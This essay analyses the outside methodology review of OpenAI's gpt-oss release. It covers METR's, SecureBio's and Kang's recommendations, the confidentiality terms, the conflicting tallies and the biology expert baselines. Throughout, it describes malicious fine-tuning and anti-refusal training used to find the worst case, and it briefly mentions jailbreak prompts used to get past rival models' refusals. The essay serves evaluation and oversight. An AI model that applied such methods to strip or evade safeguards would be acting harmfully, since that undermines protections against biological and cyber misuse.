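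The rule also favours small changes. In that time OpenAI could rerun a benchmark or add a data set. It probably could not run a laboratory trial to test whether the model helped novices, although such a trial would give more direct evidence of High biological capability than a benchmark does. Further pretraining on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out might also have taken too long. OpenAI has not said whether the rule excluded either experiment.

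A reviewer might also have concluded that only a slow experiment could settle the question. That would have been relevant to the launch decision, because OpenAI could postpone the launch, as it did twice. Neither OpenAI's account nor METR's mentions any loosening of the 14-day limit.

An earlier version of the guidelines also allowed recommendations about mitigations, which are measures to reduce a risk. OpenAI later dropped these recommendations from the scope, and METR does not explain why. With an open-weight model, the developer has to take most such measures before release, for example by filtering the training data more strictly or making the safeguards harder to remove through further training. Under the final rules, the reviewers could help OpenAI find out how dangerous the model might become, but not advise on making it less dangerous. METR's submission did include one low-priority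 mitigation, perhaps because the earlier guidelines allowed it, and three requests for information, which fit the conditions less well.

The recommendations went to both OpenAI's researchers and the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), so the SAG had criticism from people other than the researchers whose work it was judging. Neither OpenAI nor METR describes how the SAG used the recommendations.

### What METR did not assess

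METR calls the scope "intentionally narrow". It left aside the model's overall capabilities, as well as the merits of release and better-resourced attackers.

OpenAI also limited METR's review of the thresholds for High capability. It asked METR to consider whether OpenAI had justified the thresholds clearly and elicited the evidence properly, but not whether the justifications were valid. Judging whether a threshold was too high was therefore outside METR's task.

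OpenAI describes the review more ambitiously than METR does. In the model card, OpenAI writes that it engaged the experts to "independently review and validate" its methodology, and validating a method normally means establishing that it works. METR describes its task as helping OpenAI to answer the question about attackers. It published recommendations and an account of OpenAI's response, but it did not certify that the fine-tuning had come close to the model's real limit. OpenAI may have meant "validate" as the purpose of the review, but someone who read only the model card could easily think that the experts had validated the methodology.

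### Why OpenAI chose a methodology review

For the term "methodology review", METR refers to the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). The Forum is an industry body that OpenAI co-founded, and it published this report the day before the gpt-oss release. It groups outside assessments by their purpose:

- In confirmation, the assessor checks the developer's own tests and conclusions.
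- In robustness assessment, the assessor tests the model with different methods, usually of its own choosing.
- In supplementation, the assessor lends the developer expertise or capacity, for instance by designing a specialised test.

Methodology review is a form of confirmation in which the reviewer examines the design of the tests, looks for gaps in what they cover, and checks whether the scoring and statistics support the conclusions. For example, capture-the-flag challenges might measure the ability to attack real systems or only skill at puzzles, and the reviewer should notice if the developer has confused the two. The Forum distinguishes methodology review from replication, in which an assessor reruns the tests, and from holistic review, in which an assessor follows the whole argument from the test results to the decision to deploy.

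The Frontier Model Forum says methodology reviews are most valuable early, while the developer can still refine the design, and the gpt-oss review fits that advice well. The Forum also warns that such reviews cannot catch implementation errors or problems that emerge only during testing. For example, a reviewer could approve OpenAI's plan to train gpt-oss to find mistakes in protocols without knowing whether a bug in the scoring had stopped the model from learning. Reviewers might have found some such faults in the o4-mini transcripts, but not any that arose later in the gpt-oss-120b runs.

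OpenAI's wording makes this limit easy to overlook. In November 2025, OpenAI wrote that the gpt-oss review had demonstrated the value of "methodological confirmation". In the Forum's usage, confirmation is a kind of check, and the assessor may disagree with the developer. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) more helpfully distinguishes an evaluation, which is a particular test or measurement, from an assessment, which is a broader judgment that can rest on documents and interviews. By those definitions, METR carried out an assessment of gpt-oss but no evaluation.

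OpenAI explained its choice in the same November post. Worst-case fine-tuning needs infrastructure and technical expertise that are uncommon outside the major AI companies, so OpenAI expected that independent evaluations would not give direct insight into the worst case. It thought the outsiders would be more useful if they examined its methods and evidence.

There is a fairly strong argument against asking the external reviewers to repeat the training. OpenAI wanted an upper estimate of how dangerous the model could be made, and a small nonprofit's failure to make it dangerous would have been weak evidence about what a better-equipped attacker could do.

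It is less convincing as an argument against independent testing in general, because outsiders don't need a training cluster to test a model that OpenAI has already fine-tuned. SecureBio did this in biology. The model card names no outside tester for the cybersecurity version.

OpenAI could also have let outsiders fine-tune the model on OpenAI's computers with data of their choice. Charnock and colleagues describe ways to offer this without handing over the weights, and they consider it clearly feasible for frontier companies. Citing Wallace and colleagues, they say it is especially valuable for open-weight models. In the past, companies have offered access for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples, but OpenAI considered reinforcement learning the most suitable method here. With only that access, outsiders might have achieved less than OpenAI did, but they could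 have tried ideas that OpenAI's researchers had not thought of.

The usual objection to such deep access is that an evaluator might leak the weights or work out how the company built the model. These risks matter less when the company is about to publish the weights anyway. A leak of the version with extra biology training would have been more serious.

If OpenAI is right that few organisations outside the major AI companies can do this kind of fine-tuning, then few attackers can either, and its worst-case estimate was probably cautious for August 2025. This becomes less reassuring over time, because the weights remain available while expertise and computing power spread.

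How much outside checking a model needs depends partly on how close it is to a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far below the threshold, while a model near it might also benefit from independent methods. The Forum considers replication particularly helpful when a result falls just short of the threshold.

A methodology review may well have been enough for cybersecurity, but the fine-tuned gpt-oss came closer to the High threshold in biology. SecureBio's tests provided some independent evidence there, but neither OpenAI nor METR mentions an outsider rerunning OpenAI's own biology benchmarks.

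### Nondisclosure, approval and payment

METR discloses its nondisclosure agreement and OpenAI's right of approval at the top of its account. It says the approval process did not change its conclusions, although OpenAI asked it to remove one reference to the unpublished draft.

OpenAI has all its third-party assessors sign nondisclosure agreements, and in November 2025 it published excerpts from its contracts for pre-deployment assessments. It calls the excerpts illustrative, so the gpt-oss reviewers may have agreed to somewhat different wording. They contain these terms:

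- An assessor may publish research based on the work if the use is not commercial, the publication discloses no confidential information without permission, and OpenAI has approved it in writing beforehand.
- Confidential information includes unreleased models, unreleased versions of models and their outputs, along with anything the assessor created or discovered by using them. The terms of the contract are confidential too.
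- In one excerpt, confidentiality ends two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets.

Whether a model counts as unreleased depends on what is public when the assessor proposes to publish. Under these terms, the outputs of the ordinary gpt-oss-120b would have stopped being confidential on that ground once OpenAI released it. OpenAI never released the maliciously fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss-120b or o4-mini, so their outputs, which mattered most for the review, would have stayed confidential. If the two-year clause applied, the material OpenAI shared before the release would stop being confidential by August 2027 at the latest, except for any trade secrets, which might well include training methods.

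OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect confidential information and ensure factual accuracy, and that nondisclosure agreements let it give assessors non-public information they need. This reasoning has some merit. The reviewers learned details of the training data that the paper leaves vague, and Wallace and colleagues published only a high-level description partly to avoid helping attackers. A reviewer free to publish those details could have undone that precaution. Charnock and colleagues also list nondisclosure agreements among the ordinary safeguards that can make deeper access possible.

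The approval requirement goes beyond these reasons. The published excerpts do not limit OpenAI's grounds for refusal, set a deadline for its answer or give the assessor a way to appeal. An assessor who expects a difficult approval may also soften a report before submitting it, and readers would have no way of knowing. METR reduced this problem by describing the approval process and the kind of change OpenAI had requested.

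OpenAI says it offers all its third-party assessors compensation, as money or subsidised use of its models, and that some decline. Payment never depends on the result. Neither OpenAI nor METR says which of the gpt-oss reviewers accepted payment, if any did. Even an unpaid assessor may want to stay on good terms with OpenAI, because OpenAI controls access to its next model.

### SecureBio's three roles

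SecureBio reviewed the method, tested a fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b and supplied some of the benchmarks. The model card includes 350 of SecureBio's virology questions, which use images as well as text to test whether a model can troubleshoot laboratory experiments. Wallace and colleagues replaced this set with an updated version, the Virology Capabilities Test.

This overlap had advantages. Few organisations know enough about both virology and language models to do any of these jobs. SecureBio also had direct experience of a fine-tuned version of gpt-oss, while METR mentions only documents, transcripts and a meeting in describing its review.

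A reviewer is less independent when judging a test it wrote, and might find it awkward to tell OpenAI that the test measured risk poorly. OpenAI says the review led it to make several changes, including replacing an outdated virology evaluation with the latest version. SecureBio developed that evaluation, so a reviewer's recommendation led OpenAI to use a newer SecureBio product. OpenAI does not say which reviewer suggested the change, and it would have been good advice from any of them.

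SecureBio was involved in the methodology review, the external testing and the external benchmarks, so these checks on OpenAI's biology results are less independent of one another than they may appear. OpenAI discloses each of SecureBio's roles but does not discuss whether they might conflict. Nothing suggests that they distorted SecureBio's advice.

### Later standards for independent assessors

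Independent evaluators have since written down the terms they expect. *AI Evaluator Forum*, an announcement from the nonprofit research lab Transluce, introduced a network of independent evaluation organisations. The network's standard, AEF-1 (2025), sets out "minimum operating conditions" for third-party evaluations.

Charnock and colleagues describe AEF-1 as requiring enough technical access to assess the system characteristic in question. Evaluators should also receive relevant information about the training process and data, the developer's internal results and known vulnerabilities. If users will be able to fine-tune the model, evaluators should be able to as well.

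SecureBio, which helped develop AEF-1, published its own more detailed *Principles and Practices for Model Assessment* in 2026. The table compares these expectations with the terms of the gpt-oss review.

| Issue | gpt-oss review | Later expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning by the assessor | None reported | Available if users can fine-tune the model (AEF-1) |
| Choice of methods | OpenAI chose the methods and defined which recommendations were in scope | The assessor chooses the methods (SecureBio) |
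| Funding | Not disclosed for this review | Every public report discloses funding or the lack of it (SecureBio) |
| Other conflicts of interest | OpenAI mentioned SecureBio's roles separately | The assessor discloses any that are relevant (SecureBio) |
| Publication | METR needed OpenAI's approval | The developer can identify confidential business information for redaction, but cannot conceal unfavourable findings (SecureBio) |

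The comparison is slightly unfair to OpenAI. These standards came after the review and are meant for organisations that test models, whereas METR was assessing OpenAI's method and so could not choose it. The gpt-oss review did rather well on information, since OpenAI shared training data details and evaluation transcripts, although the transcripts were for o4-mini.

The reviewers' time is harder to compare because OpenAI's phrase "multi-week process" does not show how much of that period they spent on the material. Charnock and colleagues cite the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. That is time for the evaluator to work, so it is not comparable with OpenAI's 14-day limit on implementing a recommendation. Evaluators have often had less. External evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example,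 had about a week, and OpenAI's process may have been longer than that.

The biggest difference is over publication. SecureBio now controls the analysis and wording of its public reports. It shows them to developers in advance, withholds hazardous details and protected intellectual property, and says whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions. When disclosure is appropriate, it publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's so that readers don't see its findings out of context.

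An assessor could follow these principles under OpenAI's published contract terms as long as OpenAI used its right of approval only to protect confidential information and correct errors. OpenAI says it uses the right this way. But the wording of the excerpts would also allow OpenAI to withhold approval because it disliked a finding, and an assessor who published anyway would breach the contract.

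In its 2026 playbook, OpenAI recommends that evaluators report which claim they tested, how they elicited the model's abilities, how large a budget they used and how they checked the result. It proposes no rules on who may approve a report or what an assessor can do if the developer refuses.

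## What the reviewers recommended and what OpenAI adopted

OpenAI reports in the gpt-oss model card that METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang submitted 22 recommendations between them. It acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had marked as high urgency. It describes what it did in ten short appendix entries, but it doesn't quote the recommendations or say who made each one.

METR has described six of its 17 recommendations, the ones it considered most urgent, and judged OpenAI's response to each. These match six of OpenAI's ten entries fairly clearly. SecureBio and Kang do not appear to have published anything about their recommendations, so OpenAI's summary of its response is the only evidence of what a reviewer asked for in the other four entries.

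### The ten entries

Most of the changes concern the paper in which Wallace and colleagues describe malicious fine-tuning. The last four requests in the table are inferred from OpenAI's description of its response.

| What the reviewers asked for | What OpenAI says it did | Where the change is visible | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| State what computing power, expertise and data a low-resource attacker would have | Added wording on all three and left cost estimates for later | The paper's description of the attacker | Implemented |
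| Give clear criteria for High capability, and justify them and the use of ProtocolQA | Clarified the criteria, kept ProtocolQA and reran o3 on it | A reason for keeping ProtocolQA, but no published criteria | Partially addressed |
| Run more robustness checks on ProtocolQA | Checked for refusals, added training data and built a similar benchmark | Results on ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench in both documents | Implemented |
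| Fine-tune on biology data more like ProtocolQA | Tested such data during reinforcement learning | The paper's account of its training data | Implemented |
| Plot how scores change with more computation at test time, in biology and cybersecurity | Added plots for both | One biology plot and one capture-the-flag plot in the paper | Implemented, though METR mentions only one evaluation |
| Report refusal rates before and after fine-tuning, and separate refusals from lack of ability | Did both | Scores for the anti-refusal version in both documents, and some refusal rates in the paper | Implemented |
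| Update the virology test and make it fairer to a text-only model | Ran text-only questions and the final 322-question set | Text-only results in the paper; the card still describes an older set | None published |
| Explain the expert baselines | Specified who the experts were and how it calculated the baselines | Both documents, which disagree on one baseline | None published |
| Use better scaffolding for agents | Tested "Best of K" in cybersecurity | A plot in the paper | None published |
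| Check that the fine-tuning settings give the best performance | Consulted its own researchers and changed settings when necessary | No specific change identified | None published |

### The attacker and the cost of the attack

METR asked OpenAI to spell out its assumptions about "low-resource actors", a phrase OpenAI also uses in its appendix. The phrase is somewhat misleading because someone who read only the appendix might picture a hobbyist, while OpenAI assumes an attacker with strong training infrastructure and a large computing budget.

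METR considers the recommendation implemented because the paper now defines the attacker. That seems right, since METR had asked for assumptions and got them.

OpenAI is less consistent about costs. In the main text of the card, it says it clarified its assumptions about "adversarial fine-tuning costs", but in the appendix it says only that it had flagged future cost estimates for follow-up. The appendix seems more accurate, because the paper specifies a budget for the attacker but does not report what OpenAI's own runs cost.

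### ProtocolQA and the data for it

METR made several recommendations about ProtocolQA. It thought this evaluation was especially important to whether OpenAI would classify a model as High, because o3 had beaten the experts on the other three biology evaluations.

One of METR's urgent requests was for more robustness checks on this benchmark. METR and OpenAI both say that OpenAI met it, but they describe the response quite differently:

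- According to METR, an earlier version of ProtocolQA had overestimated performance. OpenAI fixed the problems and reran all the models.
- According to OpenAI, it checked that the model never refused a question, added training data on debugging protocols and created another benchmark. In a separate entry, it says that it reran o3 with a blocklist, a list of websites that the model may not visit.

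These accounts are compatible, but OpenAI does not mention that the earlier scores were too high, and METR does not say what had inflated them or by how much. Browsing is a plausible cause. ProtocolQA introduces errors into published protocols, so a model that finds the original online can spot the error by comparing the two. In the paper, OpenAI's researchers say they blocked sources such as protocols.io, a site where scientists share their methods. OpenAI also used a classifier to flag possible cheating in the browsing records, and people reviewed what it flagged.

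The blocklist also matters for the comparison with o3. If o3 could look up the protocols and gpt-oss could not, gpt-oss would look weaker relative to o3 than it was. Refusals could also distort the result, since a model that declines to answer scores zero whatever it knows. OpenAI's checks addressed both problems, but it is unclear whether it reran only o3, as the appendix implies, or every model.

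METR also recommended that OpenAI fine-tune on biology data that more closely resembled ProtocolQA. OpenAI did this using synthetic protocols into which o3 had inserted errors. METR counts the recommendation as implemented, citing the paper's description of this data.

OpenAI's entry on this change is probably just carelessly worded. OpenAI wrote that it tested the data "to confirm no harmful uplift", uplift being the extra help a model gives someone trying to cause harm. "Confirm" suggests that OpenAI knew the answer beforehand, and malicious fine-tuning is supposed to raise harmful capabilities as far as possible. However, the researchers did include the data in the training meant to maximise biological capability. METR's verdict covers only whether OpenAI added the data, not whether there was enough of it, or whether it was good enough, to show what a determined attacker could achieve.

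OpenAI mentions the additional protocol data in two of its ten entries, under robustness checks and under training data, so the entries are not ten separate changes.

### A benchmark that models could not have seen

The new benchmark OpenAI mentions is TroubleshootingBench. OpenAI calls it "uncontaminated", meaning that its questions and protocols are not available online, so a model should not have been trained on them and cannot find them with a browser. A high score on a contaminated test may come partly from memorization.

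The scientists who supplied the protocols had to significantly change several steps in any that came from a publication. They then wrote three questions about each protocol. Each question introduces a realistic error, such as a poor technique for breaking up tissue, and describes the failed result. The researchers received more than 100 protocols and kept 52 after other experts checked them.

In the card, OpenAI describes the benchmark as 52 protocols with three questions each, or 156 questions. According to the paper's appendix, the 12 experts in the baseline group answered only one question per protocol, and the models answered the same 52. Someone who read only the card would probably assume that the reported scores were based on three times as many questions as they were.

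METR does not list TroubleshootingBench among the reasons for its verdict on robustness. It mentions the benchmark only in a footnote, noting that o3 scored below the expert threshold on this test too. OpenAI presents the benchmark as a response to the reviewers, but neither organisation says when work on it began. Collecting more than 100 protocols, having experts check them and testing 12 specialists would be a lot to do in the 14 business days OpenAI allowed for a recommendation, so some of the work may already have been under way.

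### The virology test

The appendix and the rest of the card differ most clearly on virology. In the main text, OpenAI says it replaced an out-of-date virology evaluation with the latest version. In the appendix, it adds that it ran text-only versions of the multimodal test, which combines text with images, and used "the final 322-question dataset" for the Virology Capabilities Test.

Yet the card's results section still describes a 350-question set from SecureBio, with an average human score of 40%, and does not mention the 322-question set. The paper does use the Virology Capabilities Test, but only the 101 questions that can be answered without images, a little under a third of the full set. The 322-question result that OpenAI refers to in its appendix therefore does not seem to be in either document.

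OpenAI did not correct this when it revised the card after the first version of 5 August 2025. The revision fixed a misspelt name in the appendix and added that OpenAI had used jailbreak prompts to get past the refusals of rival open-weight models, but the revised text and OpenAI's web version still describe the 350-question set.

The change to text-only questions was sensible because gpt-oss cannot process images. If a question depends on a photograph of a failed experiment, a wrong answer from gpt-oss is not evidence that it lacks knowledge of virology. Text-only questions also allow a fair comparison with o3, which can process images.

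However, the change made it harder to compare gpt-oss with human experts. The paper gives an average expert accuracy of 22% on the original test, which included images. Experts might find the text-only questions easier or harder than the others. OpenAI says in the appendix that it reported human baselines for the updated test. It presumably means the 22% figure, but that is not a baseline for the questions gpt-oss answered.

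### The expert baselines

OpenAI also says that it specified who its experts were and how it calculated their scores. It did this quite well for some tests. For ProtocolQA, the card describes 19 experts with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience.

The ProtocolQA baseline is still confusing because the card calls the 54% a consensus score, while the paper calls it an 80th percentile. Among 19 people, the 80th percentile is roughly the score of the fourth- or fifth-best person, whereas a consensus score treats the whole group as a single test-taker.

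The paper's description is probably the correct one. ProtocolQA asks for short written answers rather than multiple-choice selections, so to find a consensus OpenAI would have had to decide which answers counted as the same. Neither document describes such a step. The card's use of "consensus" may come from the tacit knowledge test, whose baseline is a consensus.

The mistake, if it is one, does not affect the comparison with gpt-oss, which scored far below 54% even after fine-tuning. But it means OpenAI only partly achieved the clarity it lists as an adopted recommendation. The baseline for the long-form questions about biological threats is even less clear, because the paper's description of that test gives an approximate expert score of 20% without explaining how the researchers arrived at it.

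### Plots, refusals and scaffolding

METR asked for plots of inference-time scaling, which show how much a model improves when it uses more computation to answer. This matters because attackers can use more computation per answer than a standard test does. OpenAI says it added such plots for both biology and cybersecurity. METR writes that OpenAI provided them "for one eval", and points to the biology plot, but counts the recommendation as implemented.

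On this point OpenAI's description is closer to the published paper. Besides the biology plot, where many copies of the model vote on an answer, the paper contains the cybersecurity capture-the-flag curves behind the estimate of 367 attempts. METR may have overlooked those curves, or may not have counted repeated attempts as the kind of scaling it meant. Even so, one biology test is rather thin coverage, given that OpenAI used four internal biology benchmarks.

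METR asked for refusal rates before and after fine-tuning, and asked which failures came from refusal and which from a lack of ability. It accepts the paper's graphs of the anti-refusal version and description of the anti-refusal training as a response. The graphs compare scores, so readers can estimate roughly how much refusals had lowered them, but the graphs don't give refusal rates.

The paper reports some refusal rates. Before fine-tuning, gpt-oss always refused the long-form questions about biological threats and never refused the cybersecurity tests. The researchers say they did not use an anti-refusal version of o3 for the cybersecurity comparison because o3 refused only 0.7% of the time. OpenAI also states that the model never refused on ProtocolQA, the biology test that METR cared about most.

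OpenAI's appendix refers to "pre- and post-naughtification rates" without explaining "naughtification", which seems to be an in-house name for anti-refusal training.

OpenAI adopted only part of what reviewers wanted on scaffolding. The main text of the card refers to "stronger scaffolding approaches", but the appendix names only "Best of K", which chooses among several proposed next steps. OpenAI tried this method in cybersecurity, with minor gains, but declined a reviewer's recommendation to use a similar method for all the evaluations.

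Kang may have given this advice, since the paper cites research Kang co-wrote on teams of AI agents as evidence that more elaborate scaffolds can improve performance. But SecureBio or METR could equally have suggested it, and METR made three recommendations on elicitation that it has not described.

The entry on fine-tuning settings, or hyperparameters, is the hardest to check. These settings include how strongly the model adjusts after each batch of attempts, and a poor choice can make training achieve little. OpenAI says it agreed on the best settings with its own researchers and "changed when necessary", but it does not say which settings it changed or whether any change improved the scores.

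In November 2025, OpenAI wrote that the reviewers' feedback had led to changes in the final fine-tuning process. Of the ten entries, the protocol data and any hyperparameter changes best fit this description. The others mostly concern how OpenAI tested the models or reported the results.

### METR's own tally

METR sorted its recommendations by type and counted how many OpenAI had implemented:

| Type of recommendation | High urgency: implemented / made | All: implemented / made |
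|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | 4 / 4 | 5 / 7 |
| Additional evaluations | 1 / 1 | 2 / 6 |
| Mitigations | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 |
| Other information | 0 / 1 | 1 / 3 |
| Total | 5 / 6 | 8 / 17 |

OpenAI implemented most of METR's recommendations on elicitation, but only a third of those for additional evaluations. However, of the four urgent recommendations on elicitation, only the one about protocol data required OpenAI to train the model differently. The other three were for plots, refusal figures and a clearer description of the attacker. These help readers judge whether OpenAI tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities, but do not themselves bring out more of them.

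OpenAI implemented five of METR's six urgent recommendations but only three of the 11 others. METR has not described those 11, so nobody outside the review can tell whether the four evaluations OpenAI did not run were minor additions or substantial tests.

METR also writes that OpenAI indicated in the model card that it had incorporated 9 of METR's 17 recommendations. No version of the card gives that figure or breaks the total down by reviewer. METR may have matched OpenAI's entries to its own list, or relied on OpenAI directly, since OpenAI had told METR which recommendations it adopted.

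The difference between 9 and METR's own total of 8 is probably due to the request for clear High criteria. OpenAI lists it among the recommendations it implemented, whereas METR calls it only partially addressed and leaves it out of its total.

### Why the totals do not add up

Since OpenAI counted the recommendations of all three reviewers and METR counted its own, subtraction ought to show what SecureBio and Kang contributed. It gives impossible results:

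| | All reviewers, according to OpenAI | METR's own, according to METR | Remainder for SecureBio and Kang |
|---|---|---|---|
| All recommendations | 22 | 17 | 5 |
| High urgency | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Lower urgency | 10 | 11 | −1 |
| High urgency, adopted | 9 | 5, or 6 with the partially addressed one | 4 or 3 |
| Lower urgency, adopted | 2 | 3 | −1 |

METR and OpenAI must have counted somewhat different things, because their figures conflict. Taken together, the figures imply that SecureBio and Kang made six urgent recommendations but only five recommendations in total. METR also reports that OpenAI adopted three recommendations of lower urgency, while OpenAI reports adopting only two from all the reviewers.

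The most likely explanation is that OpenAI merged duplicate recommendations, though it has not explained how it counted. Suppose METR and Kang both recommended better scaffolding, but only Kang marked it as urgent. OpenAI could have combined the two into one urgent recommendation, while METR would still have counted its own as less urgent.

One such overlap would be enough to make all the numbers consistent. OpenAI's 22 recommendations would then be METR's 17 plus five urgent ones that came only from SecureBio or Kang. OpenAI would have adopted nine of METR's and two of the other five, for its total of 11. The remaining three of those five would be the three urgent recommendations that OpenAI lists as not adopted.

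Alternatively, OpenAI could have combined some of METR's recommendations about ProtocolQA, leaving more of the 22 for the other reviewers, or changed some of the urgency labels. But METR's published list of six includes none of the three urgent recommendations that OpenAI declined. If that list is complete and OpenAI kept the reviewers' labels, SecureBio or Kang considered those three urgent.

OpenAI reports in the card that it adopted 11 recommendations, but it lists only ten entries in the appendix. One entry may combine two recommendations, or the missing one may be a change that OpenAI mentions only in the main text, where it says it clarified what each evaluation can show and improved its reporting of success rates on individual tasks.

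OpenAI later wrote that it had recorded the recommendations it adopted "in the paper and the system card", but the paper contains no list of them. The paper thanks Kang, METR and SecureBio for their feedback but does not say whose feedback led to which changes.

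## What OpenAI declined, and the undisclosed threshold for High capability

OpenAI did not act on 11 of the 22 recommendations. In the model card, OpenAI gives its reasons for declining three of them, all of which reviewers had marked as highly urgent:

- use best-of-N scaffolding in every evaluation
- drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds for High capability
- calculate a combined score for a closed model and an open one, in which the open model answers whatever the closed model refuses

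The ProtocolQA request matters most because OpenAI's case for gpt-oss relied on o3 being below High capability, and o3's classification may have depended on that one test.

### Best-of-N scaffolding

In best-of-N, a model answers a question several times, and a judge, often another language model, picks the answer to submit. OpenAI replied that it had already run some scaffolding experiments elsewhere and expected little from repeating all the evaluations.

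Little evidence supports that expectation in biology. Wallace and colleagues tried a related method in cybersecurity, with small gains. In biology they tried only voting, on a single multiple-choice test, and voting can fail where best-of-N succeeds. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in three of ten attempts and gives the same wrong answer in the other seven. Voting submits the wrong answer, but a good judge could pick a correct one.

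Voting is also awkward for ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, where the model writes its answers instead of choosing from a list. Best-of-N would have suited both tests, which were the ones where gpt-oss did worst against the experts. Wallace and colleagues list best-of-N with a language-model judge among the methods that might have raised their scores.

OpenAI's own policy also favours the reviewer. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI says its evaluations should use "the best presently-available scaffolds".

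OpenAI may still have been right that the gains would be small. The tuned gpt-oss would have needed about 26 more points on ProtocolQA to match the experts, and none of the extra methods in cybersecurity added more than four. The margins were narrower on TroubleshootingBench, where it would have needed about six more correct answers out of 52 to match the experts and three or four to match o3. But o3 might have improved with best-of-N too, and then OpenAI would have had to reconsider whether o3 was below High.

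### Using a closed model and an open one together

An attacker can use more than one model, for example by taking most questions to a strong closed model and using the open model only for those the closed one refuses. The appendix entry is terse, but the reviewer seems to have wanted OpenAI to score the closed model's refusals as zero, then substitute the open model's answers and measure how much the score rose.

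OpenAI declined because closed models had not refused its harmless proxy tasks, apart from the Gryphon long-form questions about biological threats. This left few refused tasks for an open model to answer instead. The paper's results support this reasoning, since o3 also almost never refused the cybersecurity tasks.

The published scores allow a rough version of the calculation for the Gryphon questions. The released o3 would score about zero because it refuses. If the tuned gpt-oss answered the questions o3 refused, the combined score would be about 71.5%, almost the same as o3 scored without its refusals, so an attacker would recover nearly everything the refusals had withheld. But DeepSeek R1-0528 and Qwen 3 Thinking, both existing open models, scored slightly higher than gpt-oss on these questions, so an attacker who got past their refusals could already have done the same with either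 one.

That partly supports OpenAI's decision, though not quite its reason. If closed models rarely refuse the test questions, the tests can't measure how much an open model would help with questions that closed models do refuse. To measure that, OpenAI would have needed a set of more openly malicious tasks, which it might not have been able to build within its limit of 14 business days.

### The other eight

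OpenAI has not described the remaining eight recommendations, which reviewers had marked as less urgent, or published its reasons for declining them. In November 2025, OpenAI wrote that "we provided rationales for those we did not adopt", but did not say to whom. METR reports receiving such rationales, so the statement is accurate if OpenAI meant the reviewers, but the public has reasons for only three of the 11.

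If OpenAI merged overlapping recommendations, as the conflicting totals suggest, all eight that it declined could have come from METR. By METR's tally, they would then be four additional evaluations, two recommendations on elicitation, one mitigation and one request for information.

The mitigation was outside the review's final scope, which would explain why OpenAI declined it. The omission of the four evaluations from the public account is more serious. OpenAI may have thought them redundant, too slow or unlikely to reveal anything, and each reason would imply something different about how complete its testing was.

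### The request to drop ProtocolQA

A reviewer argued that ProtocolQA only imperfectly covers the risk from real-world troubleshooting. OpenAI acknowledged the test's limitations but kept it, because it gave "a unique safety signal" and removing it would have left a major gap. OpenAI added that broader changes to its criteria were out of scope for this release.

"Unique" seems a little strong, because in the same appendix OpenAI describes its new TroubleshootingBench as similar to ProtocolQA. But the errors in TroubleshootingBench are subtler, so a model might do well on one test and badly on the other.

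What dropping ProtocolQA would have meant for the verdict depends on how OpenAI combines its test results. By METR's count, o3 had beaten the experts on the other three biology tests. There are several possible rules:

- **A model must beat the experts on every test to count as High.** ProtocolQA was then all that kept o3 below the line. Without it, o3 would have counted as High, and so would the tuned gpt-oss, which beat the experts on the same three tests.
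- **Beating the experts on any one test is enough.** Both models would already have been High, so OpenAI cannot have been using this rule with these baselines.
- **OpenAI weighs the results together.** Dropping ProtocolQA would have removed a reason for thinking that the models were below High, but might not have changed the conclusion.

Under the first rule, the reviewer's proposal would have made the release much harder to justify. OpenAI also had a good reason to keep the test, because a later model that did well on it would have a skill that earlier models lacked.

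The verdict depends less on ProtocolQA because o3 and the tuned gpt-oss also fell short of the experts on TroubleshootingBench. If OpenAI counted the new test, both models would have stayed below High without ProtocolQA, even under the strictest rule.

However, it is rather weak support for o3's classification. o3 missed the experts' score by only about two questions out of 52. OpenAI set that score at the 80th percentile of 12 experts and has not published the median, which o3 might have beaten. Nor has it said whether it chose the 80th percentile before seeing how the models did. TroubleshootingBench was also not among the tests OpenAI reported when it classified o3 in April 2025.

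OpenAI lists its decision to keep ProtocolQA under both the recommendations it implemented and those it did not adopt. In the first list, it says it clarified its criteria and "explicitly retained ProtocolQA as a required component of the assessment". In the second, it says it refused to remove the test. The decision probably appears twice because METR asked OpenAI to justify including ProtocolQA, while another reviewer asked OpenAI to drop it. Keeping the test with an explanation partly met METR's request and rejected the other reviewer's.

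### Which expert baseline?

METR's count of three tests out of four also depends on the choice of baseline, because OpenAI publishes two for some tests. OpenAI's April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini reports that o3 scored above the median expert on ProtocolQA but below the higher baseline of 54%. Three months later, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gave a lower score for o3. OpenAI explained that it had done more to remove contamination since reporting the earlier figure of 43%. The 43% figure is probably the overestimate that METR says OpenAI fixed.

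The table compares o3 and the tuned gpt-oss with ChatGPT Agent, a product that can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user.

| Test and expert baseline | o3 | ChatGPT Agent | gpt-oss tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions, about 20% | Above | Above | Above |
| Multimodal virology, average of 40% | Above | Above | Above |
| Tacit knowledge, 80th percentile of 63% | Above | Above | Above |
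| Tacit knowledge, consensus of 80% | Below | Below | Below |
| ProtocolQA, median of 42% | Above in April 2025, below after the correction | Below | Below |
| ProtocolQA, higher baseline of 54% | Below | Below | Below |
| TroubleshootingBench, 80th percentile of 36.4% | Below | Not reported | Below |

In April 2025, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) found o3 to be below High. o3 beat the experts on all four of the tests OpenAI used then if the lower baseline is taken for each test, though its margin on ProtocolQA was about one question out of 108. With the higher baselines, it beat them on only two. METR's count of three out of four matches the lower baselines after the correction.

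So the same model could pass two, three or four tests depending on choices OpenAI has not explained. The correction was sensible, but it moved o3 across a published baseline after OpenAI had classified the model.

### Why OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High

OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology, but not the corrected o3 or the tuned gpt-oss. It can't have based that distinction on the published baselines, because wherever it reported results for all three models, they either all scored above each baseline or all scored below it.

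OpenAI called the decision precautionary. It had no "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT Agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. But its earlier models had been close to the High threshold, and ChatGPT Agent was somewhat better. OpenAI reasoned that several small improvements could together take a model over the threshold even if none looked important on its own.

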